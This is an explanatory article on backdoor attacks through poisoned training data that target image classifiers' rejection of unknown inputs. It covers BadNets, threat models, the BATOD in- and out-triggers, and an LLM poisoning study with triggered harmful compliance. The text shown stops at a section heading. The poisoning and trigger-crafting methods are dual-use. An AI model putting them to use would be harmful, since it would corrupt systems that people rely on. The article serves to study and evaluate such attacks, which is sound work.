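# Backdoor attacks on open-set recognition and outlier detection through poisoned training data

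## How a classifier rejects unknown inputs, and how poisoned data plants a backdoor

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. In use, it will also receive pictures that belong to none of them, and methods for open-set recognition and outlier detection allow it to reject those. In a backdoor attack through poisoned training data, the attacker alters some of the training examples so that the model learns a hidden behaviour, which appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or object called the trigger. If the attack targets this rejection, the system may accept an unknown object as a familiar one or reject a familiar one.

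Suppose a car's camera feeds a classifier trained on four classes: car, pedestrian, cyclist and road sign. A sofa has fallen off a lorry and lies in the lane. No training image showed a sofa, and the classifier has no output for one. It will return one of its four classes anyway, because it divides all of the probability among them. The car's makers would prefer it to reject the input, so that the planning software can brake or hand over to the driver. *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) includes a similar test, which uses street images from the Cityscapes dataset and has a model separate common urban elements from uncommon objects.

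The four classes make up the closed set, and everything else the camera may capture is the open set. An input from the known classes is an inlier, and any other input is an outlier. Ordinary, or closed-set, classification assumes that every input is an inlier.

Three research traditions deal with unknown inputs, and they differ mostly in what the model has to learn from and what it has to return. In open-set recognition, the model must name the inputs from known classes and reject the rest. The unknown inputs are typically of the same general kind as the known ones, such as a sofa filmed by the same camera on the same road. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the model only has to decide whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The difference need not be a new class; mud on the lens would count. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution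 Detection* (2021) traces the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. In anomaly detection, the designers usually have normal data, few or no labelled anomalies, and often no classes to name. For example, a camera over a production line may have filmed only sound parts, but the software must pick out a cracked one.

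The line between open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is not sharp. A model trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, may have to flag pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. Researchers call this OOD detection, although the outliers are similar everyday photographs of different things. Taghavi and Mirzaei treat open-set recognition and OOD detection as two settings of one task, outlier detection. The part these settings share matters most to an attacker. In both, the software scores how familiar an input is and compares the score with a cut-off.

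### Scoring how familiar an input is

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for class k on input x, and the sum runs over all the classes. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the results:

MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x)

The system rejects inputs using a threshold c. It accepts x and assigns it the top class if MSP(x) is at least c, and rejects x otherwise. Some works apply the same rule with the sign reversed, so that a high score means a strange input. For example, *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) flags x when −maxₖ fₖ(x) exceeds the threshold, where f is the vector of class probabilities.

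Suppose a clear photograph of a car produces the logits 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the sofa produces 2, 1.5, 1 and 1. The softmax gives the class "car" a probability of 0.97 for the first image. For the sofa, the top probability is only 0.43, where 0.25 is the lowest possible value with four classes. With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier accepts the car and rejects the sofa. The designers have to choose that threshold, and a higher one rejects more real cars while a lower one accepts more sofas.

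The method relies on the observation that networks usually make their most confident predictions on inputs that resemble the training data, but this does not always hold. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class received an average probability of 91%. They attributed such results to the exponential in the softmax, which grows so fast that a small increase in one logit can change the output substantially. They concluded that the probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own but is still useful for comparing inputs.

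The energy score, −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), is an alternative to MSP that keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax normalization removes. Another alternative, the nearest-neighbour score, measures how far the input lies from the closest training examples in the network's internal features. A third group of methods measures the distance to a central point instead. The Mahalanobis distance, which *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* presents alongside MSP, is the distance to an average, adjusted for the spread of the data. Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector, uses a single centre for all normal data.

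### Measuring a detector with the AUC

Researchers usually want to compare detectors without choosing a threshold, so they use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). The curve plots the rate of correct acceptances against the rate of false acceptances as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random inlier scores as more familiar than a random outlier.

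Suppose three inliers score 0.97, 0.90 and 0.62, and three outliers score 0.70, 0.43 and 0.35. The inlier scores higher in eight of the nine possible inlier-outlier pairs; the exception is 0.62 against 0.70. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 89%. An uninformative score would give an AUC of about 50%.

If an attacker raises the three outliers' scores to 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, the outlier scores higher than the inlier in all nine pairs. The AUC falls to 0%, well below chance, and any threshold low enough to admit one inlier also admits every outlier.

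A high AUC does not show how the detector behaves at the threshold its designers choose. The first set of scores has an AUC of 89%, but at a threshold of 0.65 the detector rejects one inlier and accepts one outlier. Hendrycks and Gimpel add that AUC is not ideal when one group is far more common than the other, as is surely the case when the outliers are sofas on motorways. They also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which accounts for the base rates.

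Their own AUC figures indicate how well MSP worked in 2016. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached 95% when the outliers were photographs of scenes from another collection, and a CIFAR-100 classifier reached 91%. The digit classifier reached 85% against letters in printed typefaces. It still reached 90% against the random noise, despite those confident answers, because real digits tended to score even higher. MSP did worst when the outliers resembled the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text reached only 61% when the outliers were weblog text. These were small networks by later standards. Five years on, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* still described MSP as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to beat.

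### A backdoor step by step

None of this involves an adversary. The standard way of planting a backdoor in an image classifier comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). That attack was designed to make a network assign the wrong label, not to affect whether it rejects an input.

They began with MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and a small, ordinary network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was always dark in the original images. They copied a random portion of the training images, added the bright pixel to each copy, and gave it a false label they chose, such as "5" for an image of a 1. They then trained the network on the original images and the altered copies together. At test time, the network classified digits correctly unless they had the pixel, in which case it gave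 the attacker's label.

The attack works because the training algorithm cannot distinguish false labels from true ones. It adjusts the weights to reduce the error over all the examples, and in the stamped copies the pixel is the feature that predicts the label. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the trained network that appeared dedicated to recognising the trigger.

They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor. On stamped images, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. A harder version of the attack, in which the pixel makes the network label every digit as the next one up, failed on 0.56% of stamped images. A customer who tests the network on ordinary images would therefore not notice the backdoor,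 because none of those images contains the trigger.

The experiment that made the work well known used a dataset of 8,612 images of American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. The backdoored networks classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs, 94.2% of those with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A threshold on MSP would not help there, because 95% is a typical score for a familiar input.

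One sign is weak evidence of how well the attack works on the street, where light, angle and distance vary. The claim that clean accuracy hardly suffers also needs qualifying, because one class suffered much more than the average. Averaged over the classes, the three backdoored networks scored 87.1% to 90.2% on clean images, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. But the network with the bomb trigger classified only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs correctly, against 88.3% for the network without a backdoor. A customer who checked each class separately might well have become suspicious.

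Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, give the general form. Let f be the trained model, x an input with true label y, τ(x) the same input with the trigger, and t the label the attacker wants. The attack succeeds to the extent that both of these hold:

f(x) = y and f(τ(x)) = t

The attacker plants the backdoor by adding pairs (τ(x), ỹ) to the training data. In a dirty-label attack, such as BadNets, the label ỹ is false and usually equal to t. In a clean-label attack, the samples keep their correct labels. For example, the attacker might put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so that the model learns to treat it as another sign of that class. A person who checks the labels will find nothing wrong with them. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples than dirty-label attacks, according to *Adversarial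 Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. A plausible reason is that the image's ordinary features already predict the label, so the trigger adds little.

Almost every paper on the subject reports a poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker has altered or added. Gu and colleagues report that the digit attack still worked when stamped images made up 10% of the set. Papers differ slightly in how they count, because Gu and colleagues added stamped copies to an intact dataset, whereas Corallo and colleagues replace the originals. Adding 6,000 stamped copies to MNIST's 60,000 training images, for example, gives a rate of 10% if measured against the original set and 9.1% if measured against the enlarged one.

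The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked test inputs that get the outcome the attacker wanted, such as the 90.3% for the yellow square. It suits attacks on labels better than attacks on rejection, which target a score. Taghavi and Mirzaei therefore report two AUCs. The Benign-AUC is measured on clean test inputs, and a stealthy attack leaves it high. The Poisoned-AUC is measured on inputs that carry triggers, and a successful attack lowers it.

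### Three kinds of attacker

How worrying a result is depends on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. The weakest attacker only supplies data. Corallo and colleagues, for example, assume a malicious provider who can change a fraction of the samples and their labels but takes no part in the training and does not know the model's design. An attacker who cannot change labels is limited to clean-label attacks. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as a natural case, since anyone can submit a file to a threat-sharing service but antivirus tools decide its label.

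An attacker who controls the training can do much more than one who only supplies data. This was the setting of BadNets, where a customer pays an outside firm to train a network. In some of their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or batch size before the training would converge. An attacker who only supplies data could not have made those changes, so the results are not straightforward evidence of what that attacker can do.

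*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest cloud provider that trains models for customers. The customer sends a clean dataset, a training procedure and a model design, and receives a finished model. The provider can use any amount of poisoned data and depart from the procedure in any way. In the extreme case, just reordering the training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Defences that search the training data for poison don't help this customer, who never sees the data the provider used. Jia and colleagues criticise papers proposing defences for rarely studying such an adversary.

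The third attacker edits a model after its training. Gu and colleagues tried a simple edit on their traffic-sign network, in which certain neurons fired only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 and passed the network on for retraining on Swedish signs. The edit lowered accuracy on Swedish signs stamped with the trigger from 61.6% to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks on the model itself model poisoning, as opposed to data poisoning. They note that these attacks are most common in supply chains and in federated learning, where many participants train one model by sending updates.

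All three attackers must also get the trigger into the input when the system is in use, by sticking something on a sign or altering an image file. According to the NIST taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data. Success rates don't measure how hard it is to insert the trigger, which is a real obstacle, because they assume the trigger is already present.

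### How poisoned data gets in

The web is the most open route for poisoned data. Developers of large models scrape their data from many sources, and a dataset's publisher may distribute only a list of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content, so that anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's content.

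Companies also pay third parties to collect, annotate and curate data, which is why Corallo and colleagues consider a malicious data supplier realistic. Jia and colleagues are concerned with outsourced training, where the attacker is stronger. A developer can also introduce a backdoor by downloading a pre-trained model and adapting it. In the Swedish experiment, the backdoor survived retraining on clean images in weakened form. Without any direct edit to the weights, the network classified 61.6% of stamped signs correctly, compared with 70.2% for a network without the backdoor on signs with the same stickers.

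Few poisoning attacks have been documented. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult in the real world because it requires some control over the training process, and they list three cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, someone submitted variants of a ransomware family to VirusTotal so that the service would misclassify the family. All three systems kept learning from the data they received. None was an image classifier, and as NIST describes them, none of the attacks relied on a hidden trigger.

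The best recent evidence on how much poison an attacker needs comes from a study of language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish on seeing the phrase. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds per configuration and some variation in the amount of clean data.

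Poisoning with 100 documents did not work, but 250 documents planted the backdoor in models of every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, and the successful runs ended above 200. Success also depended on the absolute number of poisoned samples when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

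Souly and colleagues did not test image classifiers, and making a model produce gibberish is cruder than shifting a familiarity score, so their figure of 250 is not an estimate of how many images it takes to make a classifier accept an unknown input. The finding still casts doubt on the poisoning rate as a measure of an attack's difficulty. Poisoning 10% of MNIST takes 6,000 images, but poisoning 10% of a billion-image dataset would take a hundred million, far more than an attacker could hope to place. If the absolute number matters for image models as it did for these language models, the rates in papers on small datasets are a poor guide to how hard it would be to attack a large one.

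## Why attacking the known–unknown boundary differs from attacking class labels

In the BadNets experiment, a yellow square on a stop sign changed the label the network gave the sign. A classifier that can also reject inputs must first decide whether an input is familiar enough to label, and an attacker can target that decision instead. A backdoor that reliably changes labels may not affect whether the classifier rejects an input.

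### Which class wins, and how familiar the input looks

The system names the top class only if MSP reaches the threshold c. The largest logit determines that class, while MSP depends on the gaps between the logits, so a trigger can change either one without changing the other. With a threshold of 0.8, the earlier classifier for cars, pedestrians, cyclists and road signs would accept a clear photograph of a car with the logits 8, 1, 1 and 1, because the softmax gives "car" a probability of 0.997. If a trigger changed the logits to 1, 8, 1 and 1, the top class would be "pedestrian" and MSP would still be 0.997. If a trigger instead divided every original logit by four, "car" would still be the top class, but MSP would fall to 0.66 and the system would reject the photograph.

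A closed-set backdoor is meant to change the predicted class, whereas an open-set backdoor is meant to change the score used to decide whether an input belongs to a known class. Most of the literature defines success by the predicted class. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), for example, considers a backdoor successful if the network misclassifies source-class inputs with the trigger as a target class but still labels inputs without the trigger as a clean network would. The source and target classes both belong to the closed set, so this definition doesn't cover inputs from outside it.

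Other definitions are broader. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), which proposes that defenders plant their own backdoors as traps, describes a backdoor as a universal shortcut from the input space to the target label. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) defines a backdoored model as one that misclassifies any input containing the trigger as the target class. Taken literally, "any input" includes the sofa in the lane. But neither definition sets a minimum for the network's confidence, so a target class that wins with a probability of 0.4 would satisfy both without passing the threshold.

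According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), backdoor research on vision has focused mainly on image classification because the task is fundamental and relatively simple. The paper adds that more recent work increasingly covers object detection, segmentation and face recognition. Taghavi and Mirzaei argue that the focus on closed-set performance left the threat to outlier detection unexamined.

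### Two errors, and who gains from each

Let τ(x) again be the input x with the trigger. An attack on the rejection can cause two errors:

- **False acceptance:** x is an outlier, but MSP(τ(x)) ≥ c.
- **False rejection:** x is an inlier, but MSP(τ(x)) < c.

Neither condition includes the label. The label can still matter to the attacker, because a car that accepts the sofa as a pedestrian will probably brake, while a car that accepts it as a road sign may not.

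False acceptance benefits an attacker who wants the system to treat something unfamiliar as routine. The attacker could be a stranger at a gate that should open only for enrolled faces, or a supplier whose parts have a new kind of flaw. The attacker usually controls the object and has time to put the trigger on it.

False rejection benefits someone who wants a system to stop, slow down or call for help. A competitor might want a rival's good parts sent to manual inspection. The attacker often has to get the trigger onto something that belongs to someone else, which is harder. A rejection is also the safer failure in many systems, because a person or a fallback routine takes over. But known objects are usually much more common than unknown ones, so a trigger that spreads could cause many interruptions. Operators who tire of them may lower the threshold and so admit more real outliers.

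The errors also differ in how easily an attacker can cause them through training data. To make a stop sign pass as a speed-limit sign, Gu and colleagues only had to label the poisoned images "speed limit". An ordinary classifier's training set has no "unknown" label, so an attacker who wants a known object rejected must lower the network's confidence indirectly.

An accuracy test exposes neither error. The test images come from the known classes, because an outlier such as a sofa has no correct label among the four, and they do not contain the trigger. The usual accuracy figure also measures how often the correct class scores highest, without applying a rejection threshold. A trigger that divides the logits by four would therefore go unnoticed even if a customer obtained it and stamped it on the test images, since every label would stay correct. Testing rejection on ordinary outliers does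 not help either, because a stealthy attack leaves the Benign-AUC high.

A small loss of accuracy may hint that a model is backdoored. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari et al., 2025) compared backdoored classifiers with clean ones across several datasets and network designs, and found a small drop in accuracy for every attack tested. But a customer who received only one model has no clean version to compare it with, and would probably attribute a small drop to chance or to the training.

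### An ordinary trigger on an unknown input

Attacking labels and attacking rejection are different goals, but an attack designed for labels could also damage rejection, as the four-class example illustrates.

The sofa's logits are 2, 1.5, 1 and 1. Its MSP is 0.43, and with a threshold of 0.8 the system rejects it. Now suppose that an attacker has planted an ordinary backdoor with "road sign" as the target class, and that the trigger adds 10 to the fourth logit of any image. The car's logits become 8, 1, 1 and 11:

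MSP = e¹¹ / (e⁸ + e¹ + e¹ + e¹¹) ≈ 0.95

The system accepts the car as a road sign, which is what the attacker intended. The sofa's logits become 2, 1.5, 1 and 11:

MSP = e¹¹ / (e² + e¹·⁵ + e¹ + e¹¹) ≈ 0.9998

The system also accepts the sofa, and does so with more confidence than it accepts the stamped car, because the sofa has nothing like the car's own logit of 8 to compete with the trigger. The attacker did not need to consider unknown objects to get this result.

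A different familiarity score would not prevent the attack. The energy score, which is lower for more familiar inputs, is −8.00 for the clean car and −2.85 for the clean sofa. The trigger lowers the sofa's energy to −11.00, well below the clean car's.

The example assumes that the trigger adds the same amount to the logit whatever the picture shows. There is some reason to expect this when a backdoor sends every class to one target, because the poisoned images then have little in common except the trigger and the label. For their theoretical analysis, Mirzaei and colleagues use a linear model in which the output is a weighted sum w·x and the trigger is a vector t added to the image. The output for a stamped image is then

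w·(x + t) = w·x + w·t

and the trigger contributes w·t for a car, a sofa or random noise alike. They also derive that the backdoored model's sensitivity to small changes in its input grows at least in proportion to (m/n)‖t‖, where m is the number of poisoned samples, n the number of clean ones and ‖t‖ the size of the trigger. More poison and a larger trigger should therefore give a stronger shortcut. The analysis covers linear models and an approximation of two-layer networks, and real image classifiers are neither.

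The assumption looks much weaker for a backdoor that sends each class to a different one, such as the digit attack that turned every digit into the next one up. The network then has to use both the trigger and the rest of the image. If the trigger only shifted the sofa's logits by one class, the sofa's MSP would stay at 0.43 and the system would still reject it. Such a backdoor could give the wrong label every time without affecting rejection.

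The strength of the trigger matters as well, and not in an obvious way. Here are the results for the same two images with different amounts added to the "road sign" logit:

| Added to the fourth logit | Car: top class and MSP | Outcome | Sofa: MSP | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | car, 0.997 | accepted | 0.43 | rejected |
| 3 | car, 0.98 | accepted | 0.79 | rejected |
| 6 | car, 0.73 | rejected | 0.987 | accepted |
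| 10 | road sign, 0.95 | accepted | 0.9998 | accepted |

With 6 added, the trigger is too weak to change the car's label, so a researcher who measured the ordinary attack success rate on pictures of cars would record 0% and conclude that the backdoor had failed. Yet both open-set errors occur. The system accepts the sofa as known because a small increase is enough when no class scores high, and it rejects the car as unknown because the probability is now split between "car" and "road sign". In this example, the system accepts the sofa once the trigger adds about 3.1 and rejects the car when it adds between about 5.6 and 8.4.

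How often real triggers fall in that middle range is an open question. An attack that changes more than 90% of labels presumably produces a stronger push, but a worn sticker, a poor camera angle or a small number of poisoned samples might well produce a weaker one.

### How to read a Poisoned-AUC

Taghavi and Mirzaei claimed in December 2024 that existing backdoor attacks barely affect open-set performance. This is plausible because those attacks were designed to move inputs from one known class to another, not across the boundary around all the known classes. But the four-class example suggests that an ordinary trigger can also move an unknown input across that outer boundary, so the claim needs checking against the paper's numbers.

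BATOD is an attack built to disguise unknown inputs as known and known inputs as unknown. Most of the earlier attacks run as baselines for it have a Poisoned-AUC between 40% and 60%. With BadNets on the Cityscapes street images, for instance, the AUC is 79.8% without triggers and 55.3% with them.

A drop to 55% is substantial by itself. Chance is 50%, so the detector lost 24.5 points of its 29.8-point advantage over chance, which leaves it of little use to someone who relies on it. The baselines look weak only in comparison with an attack that aims for 0%.

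An AUC near 50% is also not enough to determine what happened to the unknown inputs, because the AUC depends on which test inputs carry the trigger. Suppose the test set contains some sofas, plus clear pictures split equally among the four classes. Each clear picture has a logit of 8 for its true class and 1 for each of the others. The table gives the outcomes for the trigger that adds 6 and the one that adds 10, both with a threshold of 0.8. "Mislabelled" means accepted under a wrong class.

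| Trigger | Stamped inputs | AUC | Unknown accepted | Known rejected | Known mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| adds 6 | unknown only | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| adds 6 | known only | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| adds 6 | both | 25% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| adds 10 | unknown only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| adds 10 | known only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| adds 10 | both | 25% | 100% | 0% | 75% |

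With the stronger trigger, the same model yields an AUC of 0%, 25% or 100% depending on which images the tester stamps. When both known and unknown images carry the trigger, the 25% comes from the road signs. They already belong to the target class, so the trigger makes them score as more familiar than the stamped sofas, while the other three known classes score below the sofas. Real scores vary much more than these. If the trigger almost entirely determines the score of every stamped image, the ranking becomes nearly random and the AUC approaches 50%, even though the system accepts every stamped outlier.

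The AUC can miss the attack even when only the sofas carry the trigger. With the weaker trigger, which adds 6, a stamped sofa scores 0.987 and a clean car scores 0.997, so the ranking and the AUC are still perfect. But the system accepts every stamped sofa, because 0.987 is far above the acceptance threshold of 0.8.

An AUC close to 0% means that the detector ranks inliers and outliers in the wrong order, which a trigger that raises all the scores together will not usually achieve. Mirzaei and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study by Azizmalayeri and colleagues (2022), in which an attacker used adversarial perturbations, small changes computed separately for each test image, to push inliers and outliers in opposite directions without a backdoor. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and scored by MSP, the AUC fell from 97.5% to 0.2%. Even for a network trained to resist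 perturbations, it fell from 73.5% to 17.4%.

It is unclear which of these situations produced the baselines' 40% to 60%, because Taghavi and Mirzaei do not state, in their account of the evaluation or in the appendix, whether they put the baseline triggers on the inliers, the outliers or both. The interpretation of the 55.3% for BadNets on Cityscapes depends heavily on this. If only the outliers carried the trigger, one simple way to get the figure is that about 31% of them rose above every inlier while the rest kept their places, because 0.69 × 79.8% is about 55%. If both carried it, the system could have accepted every triggered outlier at any reasonable threshold and still produced this figure. If only the inliers carried it, the unknown inputs were never attacked, and the result is no evidence about false acceptance.

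### Triggers on pictures of noise

More direct evidence comes from a paper with some of the same authors, including Taghavi. Mirzaei and colleagues planted backdoors in classifiers, added the matching triggers to images far outside the training data, such as random Gaussian noise, and measured MSP. The triggers raised the scores sharply compared with those of a clean classifier, whatever attack had planted the backdoor, so the backdoored classifiers scored these images as familiar.

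They attribute this to the backdoored network overfitting to the trigger without losing much accuracy on ordinary images. This overfitting creates what they call blind spots, regions where the network mistakes unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones. Their scanner for backdoored models is based on these blind spots. The explanation fits the four-class example well, since noise has even fewer features than a sofa to compete with the trigger.

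The finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary backdoors do not affect rejection. Mirzaei and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2024 and posted it as a preprint in January 2025, a month after the preprint with the opposite claim, so the two results are roughly contemporary and the finding is not a later correction.

The noise experiment calls for caution. Mirzaei and colleagues show the effect in a chart without stating numbers, so readers cannot tell what share of the stamped images would pass a given threshold. They also had an interest in finding the effect, because their scanner depends on it. How far the scores can rise also depends on where they start. Mirzaei and colleagues assume that a clean classifier gives an unfamiliar image a top probability of about 1/k for k classes, or 10% on CIFAR-10, but Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave random noise 91%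 without any backdoor.

Noise is also unlike the objects a camera would see. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that outliers resembling the training data are easier to push into the familiar region than distant ones, because they lie closer to the classifier's decision boundary. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, they count a fish as near and a handwritten digit as far. If that holds for triggers, the results on noise understate the danger. But their evidence comes from adversarial perturbations. Real objects could also be harder to attack than noise, because they may have features of a known class, such as the wheels of an unfamiliar vehicle, that would compete with the trigger just as the car's logit did.

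The two papers' results are consistent if the baseline triggers in the December preprint were placed on both inliers and outliers. The model would then have become confident on both groups, making the ranking close to random and the AUC close to 50%, as reported. If the triggers were on outliers alone, the noise experiment suggests that the AUC should have fallen well below 50%, which it mostly did not. In that case, the effect might simply be weaker on street scenes than on noise. The first explanation seems more likely, but only a rerun of the baselines with the trigger placement stated would settle it. Until then, the claim that existing backdoors barely affect open-set performance is best treated as unsupported. The baselines suggest only that ordinary backdoors do not reliably reverse the ranking of known and unknown inputs.

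### What an evaluation should report

A tester who wanted to settle such questions would first set the threshold using only clean data, for example so that the system accepts 95% of clean inliers. They would then put triggers on the outliers alone and report the acceptance rates for triggered and clean outliers. In a separate run, they would put triggers on the inliers alone and report the share that the system rejects and the share that it accepts under a wrong label. Overall accuracy would combine these two inlier outcomes, although they benefit different attackers.

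Both runs also need a control, in which the tester feeds the same triggered images to a model without a backdoor. A large bright square may make any network rate a car as more unusual, and a familiar pattern may make it rate an unknown object as more normal. Only the difference between the two models' results is due to the poisoning. Mirzaei and colleagues made this comparison for their noise images.

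These measurements would distinguish attacks that a Poisoned-AUC cannot. In the four-class example, the weaker and the stronger trigger both produce an AUC of 25% when every test input carries the trigger. Measuring known and unknown inputs separately shows that both triggers make the system accept every sofa, but they affect known objects differently. The weaker trigger makes the system reject three quarters of them without changing any labels, while the stronger one makes it accept the same three quarters as road signs.

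## Triggers that disguise unknown inputs as known and known inputs as unknown

BATOD (Backdoor Attack for Outlier Detection) is designed to disrupt a classifier's rejection of unknown inputs, which ordinary backdoors may do by accident. Taghavi and Mirzaei introduced it in a December 2024 preprint and call it the first backdoor aimed at a classifier's open-set performance. An in-trigger raises the familiarity score of an unknown input so that the system accepts it, and an out-trigger lowers the score of a known input so that the system rejects it. In the street example, the attacker would put an in-trigger on the sofa and an out-trigger on the car.

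The detectors' reported AUCs are between 84% and 98% on clean images, and all fall below 10% on triggered images. It is much less certain how much of this drop comes from the poisoned training data, because patterns like these triggers can also fool networks nobody has tampered with.

### What the attacker has to work with

The attacker has access to 10% of the training data, much like the malicious data supplier described earlier. However, the attacker has no copy of the victim's model to test triggers on and no examples of the unknown inputs the finished system will receive.

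A surrogate model fills the first gap. It only has to be similar enough to the victim's network that a pattern which changes the familiarity score in one also changes it in the other.

The attacker fills the second gap with distorted inliers, which are images from the known classes damaged until they no longer show anything the classifier should recognise. Mirzaei and colleagues, whose scanner for backdoored models shares several components with BATOD, make their stand-ins similarly, applying three harsh transformations to each image in random order. The resulting images still look somewhat like the training data, so they count as near outliers.

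Such images may be poor substitutes for real outliers, since a scrambled photograph of a car looks little like a sofa. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, raise the same problem with defences that train on sample outliers. Those defences work only if the samples closely resemble the outliers that turn up later, and in most cases they don't. The attacker has an easier task than such a defender, because the model only has to recognise the trigger, whatever the rest of the picture shows, rather than any outlier.

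Both kinds of trigger are adversarial perturbations. The gradient of MSP with respect to the image indicates, for each pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the score. If the attacker changes every pixel slightly in the right direction, the picture looks much the same to a person but more familiar to the model. Mirzaei and colleagues use this step in their scanner:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ MSP(xₜ)))

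Here α is the step size, and Π keeps the total change to the image within a set limit ε. Repeating the step raises the score further, and replacing the plus sign with a minus lowers it. In principle, raising the score can make the surrogate classify a distorted image as known, and lowering it can make the surrogate classify an ordinary image as unknown. The differences between the original and altered images are the candidate triggers.

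### Teaching the model to be sure or unsure

If the attack ended there, the attacker would be computing perturbations on a surrogate model and hoping they also worked on the victim's model, with no backdoor involved. The poisoned samples are meant to make the perturbations work reliably by training the victim's model to respond to them.

The in-trigger is the easier of the two. The attacker adds samples that carry it to the training set, labeled as a known class, and the model learns to associate the trigger with that class, as models did with the stamped digits in BadNets. An unknown object that carries the trigger should then pass the threshold and be accepted as known.

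The out-trigger is harder, because an ordinary training set has no "unknown" label. BATOD gets round this by entering one image with an out-trigger several times, once under every label. Suppose the attacker enters the same triggered photograph of a car as a car, a pedestrian, a cyclist and a road sign. The model cannot satisfy all four labels. With K classes, its average loss on the copies is

L = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

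and the gradient for each logit is

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − 1/K

Training lowers every logit whose probability is above 1/K and raises the others, so it stops only when all the probabilities are equal. At the start, the car photograph has logits of 8, 1, 1 and 1, which give "car" a probability of 0.997. The gradient is 0.747 for the "car" logit and −0.249 for each of the other three, so the first step lowers the "car" logit and raises the rest. The average loss on the four copies starts at about 5.25. Its minimum is ln 4, or about 1.39, where every class has a probability of 0.25 and any sensible threshold rejects the car.

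The training data also contains many clean cars labeled only "car". The model can fit both these and the contradictory copies only by learning to be less confident when the trigger is present.

ALOE, one of the defences that Azizmalayeri and colleagues evaluate, uses the same target for the opposite purpose. It trains a classifier to give sample outliers a uniform label, with equal probability for every class, so that the classifier will be unsure about real outliers. A defender who controls the training can specify that label directly, but a data supplier can normally give each image only one class, so BATOD imitates the uniform label with copies of an image labelled as different classes.

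In a ten-class dataset, nine out of ten copies have a false label, and anyone who searches for identical images with conflicting labels should find them. The model also cannot learn to classify all the copies correctly, so their average loss stays at 2.30 or more however long training lasts, while the loss on most clean images falls close to zero.

At test time, another network, the discriminator, picks the trigger for each image the attacker wants to disguise, so the attacker doesn't compute a new perturbation for every input, unlike the attackers in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' tests. A trigger has to work on images that weren't used to make it.

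### How much poison the attack uses

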